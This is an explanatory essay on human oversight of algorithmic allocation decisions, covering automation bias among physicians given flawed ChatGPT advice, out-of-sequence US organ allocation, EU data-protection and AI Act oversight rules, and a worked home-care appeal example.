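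A 2025 trial shows that wrong advice from an AI can mislead even trained professionals. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half saw sound advice from ChatGPT, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group averaged about 85% and the second about 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those three were about 28 points lower.

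The trial was small and no real patient was at risk. Every group used AI, so the trial doesn't show that the doctors would have done better alone. But it is some evidence against the idea that a training course and the freedom to disagree are enough.

Reviewers may also have good personal reasons not to disagree. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, told the National Academy of Engineering's forum that it is "a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong". An operator who follows the controller and cuts off the wrong street can say that she followed the recommendation. If she overrules it and somebody dies, she has no such excuse. Ito also described what he called the moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a failure despite having little real control. For example, a driver supervising a self-driving car on a dull road can hardly keep paying attention, but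 is still blamed for the crash. Requiring a human supervisor in such cases closes the responsibility gap only on paper.

Green also objects that a nominal reviewer makes bad software easier to adopt. An agency that could not defend relying on a formula alone can say that an official always has the last word. He would rather make the agency justify using the software at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review both before the agency started using the software.

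An electricity company could fairly easily test whether its operators catch faulty recommendations, much as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the scans. In drills, it could hide 20 faulty recommendations among 200 sound ones, then count how many faulty ones the operators caught and how many sound ones they overturned. If they caught only two, the company would know not to rely on them. It would also have to decide in advance what counts as faulty, which is easy when the controller has misread a meter but hard when it has recommended leaving 9,000 homes without light rather than 4,000 without heat.

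### When people depart from the list

So far the reviewer's fault has been to do too little. American organ transplants show what can happen when people use their discretion freely.

When an organ becomes available in the United States, a computer produces a "match run", a list of patients ranked by medical urgency, distance and other criteria (HRSA, *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*). HRSA is the federal agency that oversees the transplant system. Nonprofit procurement organisations recover the organs and are supposed to offer them to hospitals in the order of the list. But their staff can skip patients, which officials call allocation out of sequence. One kidney went to a man ranked 3,557 places below the patient who should have been offered it, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025).

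Allocating organs out of sequence used to be rare. Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, put the rate at about 1% in 2019 and 18% in 2024. He chairs the group formed to deal with the problem by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the allocation rules. GAO, citing the network's website, gives 19% of organ allocations for 2024. For livers, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 40.2% across procurement organisations, and 15 of the 57 accounted for half of all the cases, according to a conference paper reported by ConsultantLive.

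The staff who skip patients have a serious defence. A kidney cannot be kept while one hospital after another turns it down, and giving it to a patient far down the list is better than throwing it away. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher, told CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, that the staff are "just trying to find a home for it". He said that organs now travel all over the country and that more of them have gone unused as a result.

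If that were the whole explanation, staff would skip the list mainly for poor kidneys, and only after many refusals. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) describes a study that tested this by comparing two kidneys from the same donor. In about half of the cases, one kidney went to a patient in the proper order and the other went out of sequence, although the two would normally be of similar quality. In these cases, staff abandoned the list at a median of 393rd place in 2020 and 28th place in 2024.

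The two groups of recipients also differed:

| | Kidney given in sequence | Kidney given out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient had private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Recipient had not yet started dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median distance travelled | 99 nautical miles | 171 nautical miles |

People who received a kidney out of sequence were also more often older, male, White or Asian, and well educated. This doesn't show that anyone meant to favour them, but the effect on a poorer patient who has spent years on dialysis is the same whether or not anyone did. Staff may have rung hospitals that tended to accept kidneys quickly, and those hospitals may have had better-off patients. Yu mentions recurring relationships between particular procurement organisations and transplant centres, which were not always near each other.

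The study also found no clear medical gain. The difference in survival between the two groups was not statistically significant, though the margin of error does not rule out a modest one. One weakness of the comparison is that one kidney of a pair can be damaged while the other is sound. But Yu says concerns about the donor or the organ did not overwhelmingly dominate the recorded reasons for refusing these kidneys. A large share of the reasons were listed only as "Other".

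FedScoop's *HHS launches public dashboard for organ donations occurring out of order* reports that the number of unused organs has risen along with line-skipping. It might have risen further if staff had kept to the list, so the two trends don't show whether skipping saves organs.

Officials have been trying to control the skipping since February 2025, when the government directed the network to write a plan for correcting it. OPTN (2025) responded to that directive. A public dashboard released in August put the share at 15.2% for that June, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency now produces compliance reports on all 55 procurement organisations and paused work on a new ranking method until the network had dealt with the skipping.

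The network's working group has proposed a standard definition of an "offer", so that staff cannot claim to have offered an organ without leaving a record. It has also proposed a separate fast route for kidneys that are hard to place. In one version, which OPTN (2026) discussed in January, several hospitals would consider a kidney at the same time, and the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepted would receive it. That would save hours without giving anybody the power to choose a recipient. OPTN (2026) recorded that by April, early data showed less skipping than in 2025, but parts of the plan were still in development or on hold.

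People still have to decide which kidneys count as hard to place. In November 2026, the federal agency that certifies organ procurement organisations dropped a related proposal to define "medically complex" organs, partly because experts could not agree on what the term meant. Its new rule relies on performance targets instead and is expected to open 35 service areas to competition, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026).

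A committee in the network reviewed allocations every month and often asked procurement organisations to explain themselves. HRSA's *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review* says that these reviews led to no meaningful action against rule-breaking, and that automated monitoring has replaced them. Software now checks whether people depart from a list that software produced. That may be a sensible division of labour, since each departure can look reasonable to a coordinator with a kidney on ice, and the bias towards better-off patients only became visible when researchers added up thousands of cases.

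The computer's order is not necessarily fair. GAO reports concerns that the ranking factors disadvantage some groups. But a coordinator who skips 500 people at night cannot correct that. The experience suggests that the town should let operators depart from the council's rules only for listed reasons, such as a faulty switch or a reported emergency, and should publish every departure along with who gained and who lost.

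### What the law requires

European law sets some limits on how far people can withdraw from these decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

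The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an agency could have an official sign each result without reading it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 would probably still apply to an aged-care system whose assessors have to accept the algorithm's answer, although a law could authorise such a system.

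Article 22 suits decisions about individuals better than decisions about districts. A controller that only counts electrically heated homes may not be making a decision, in the legal sense, about any particular tenant, even one who gets cold as a result. She would have a much stronger case that Article 22 applies if the controller used her medical records.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more directly about allocators. It classes several kinds of AI system as high-risk:

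- safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water
- systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care
- systems that assess emergency calls or set priorities for sending ambulances, police and fire crews

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They don't have to approve every decision, and oversight should fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a controller with seconds to act could comply. The Act also calls for overseers to remain aware of their tendency to trust machines too much, a warning the doctors in Pakistan had presumably heard on their course.

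The Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people have written, so the case-by-case controller would probably fall under the Act and the rule-based controller probably would not. That seems reasonable, because the council's rules are much easier to check. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, but it makes a worrying exception for critical infrastructure. An applicant for home care could therefore demand an explanation under the Act, while a tenant whose heating went off could not.

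Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties for the uses listed above now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as lifts, start on 2 August 2028. Until then, European towns will have to rely on data protection law and national rules.

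These laws deal more with who must be able to step in than with which considerations may count. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving went further and ruled out choosing between potential victims of an unavoidable crash on the basis of personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also ruled out offsetting one victim against another, but said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable. Germany's 2021 law on driverless cars includes the ban on weighing personal features.

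The National Academy of Engineering contrasts the commission's view with an online poll in which people preferred to save children over adults. The commission was therefore limiting what public opinion could decide rather than reporting it, much as the researchers in the kidney-exchange study did by keeping race out of their survey.

If the rules for power cuts copied the German ban on considering personal features word for word, the controller would perversely have to ignore a tenant's dependence on a ventilator, because it is part of her physical condition. In a car crash, a child and an adult both stand to lose their lives, so a rule that prefers the child treats the adult's life as worth less. But in a power cut, the tenant stands to lose her life and her neighbour a hot dinner. The town could preserve the purpose of the ban by letting the controller use personal features to judge how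 badly a cut would hurt somebody, but never how much that person matters. The controller could then treat old age as a sign of danger from cold, but not as a reason to think that an old person has less to lose.

The distinction is harder to draw when benefit is measured in years of life, as in the allocation of donor livers in Britain, because estimating how many years a patient stands to gain means taking her age into account.

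### One appeal, from the letter to the bill

Suppose a county provides 3,000 hours of home care a week to 100 people, an average of 30 hours each. Mrs Rowe, who is 81 and has had a stroke, has been getting 30 hours. After her yearly assessment, the formula gives her 18.

If the letter gives only the figure "18 hours", she has nothing to argue about. She needs to see the answers the assessor recorded and which of them determined the result. The most useful sentence might be "If you needed help to get out of bed, you would receive 26 hours." In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that handing over a complicated formula is not an adequate explanation, and suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result might be. The letter should also include how to appeal, by when, and whether her hours will continue in the meantime.

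Mrs Rowe sees the mistake at once. The assessor came at ten in the morning, when she can get up by herself, but by evening she can't. The assessor should be able to correct this factual error the same day and run the formula again, which gives 26 hours.

Mrs Rowe also says that her husband, who used to lift her in the bath, has hurt his back. The formula that sets her hours of care has no question about this, so someone needs the power to depart from it, preferably a nurse who took no part in the first assessment and who has to give written reasons. The nurse visits and adds four hours. If Mrs Rowe had instead complained that the formula gives too little care to everyone who has had a stroke, her complaint should have gone to whoever wrote the formula rather than to the nurse, because changing it only for the person who complains would be unfair to others with the same condition.

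The time limit should depend on what could happen while she waits. The simplest protection is to keep her at 30 hours until the appeal ends. If that takes three weeks and she loses, the county will have given her 36 hours of care that somebody else might have used, a modest loss compared with leaving her in bed. A new applicant has no existing hours to keep, so she would need a provisional decision within a day or two.

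Mrs Rowe ends up with 30 hours of care a week, 12 more than the formula first gave her. If the budget is fixed, the extra hours have to come from other people. Spread over the other 99 clients, each would lose about seven minutes a week, which hardly anyone would notice. But 50 successful appeals of the same size would take 600 hours a week from the 50 people who had not appealed, or 12 hours each. Some of those who lost hours might need the care more than those who won their appeals.

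The county could set aside 90 hours for appeals. This would take 54 minutes a week from each client from the start and cover seven appeals like Mrs Rowe's. An eighth would require more money or a new formula. By then, the county should suspect that the fault also affects people who haven't complained. If several appeals concern morning visits, it should check the time of every visit and correct the other records without waiting for anyone to ask.

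Appeals favour people who have the energy to make them, or a relative who can help with the forms. Discretion over kidneys seems to have helped patients who were already better off, and an appeals office that deals only with people who come to it could do the same. The people who lose out when somebody else succeeds are also easy to overlook, and they cannot appeal against a decision they have not been told about. GAO reports that American patients generally do not learn when a hospital turns down an organ on their behalf, and Yu says that hospitals may not know that a procurement organisation has bypassed them.

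An appeal against a power cut has to come before the cut, because afterwards it can only lead to compensation and a better record for next time. The company could write to all households in autumn to tell them what information it holds about them, how soon their street would lose power and what evidence would change this. A tenant whose ventilator is missing from the list could then send a doctor's note, and an official could add her within a day. Unless the company can keep a single home connected, it will have to spare her whole street and cut off another one earlier, and it should write to the people on that street too.
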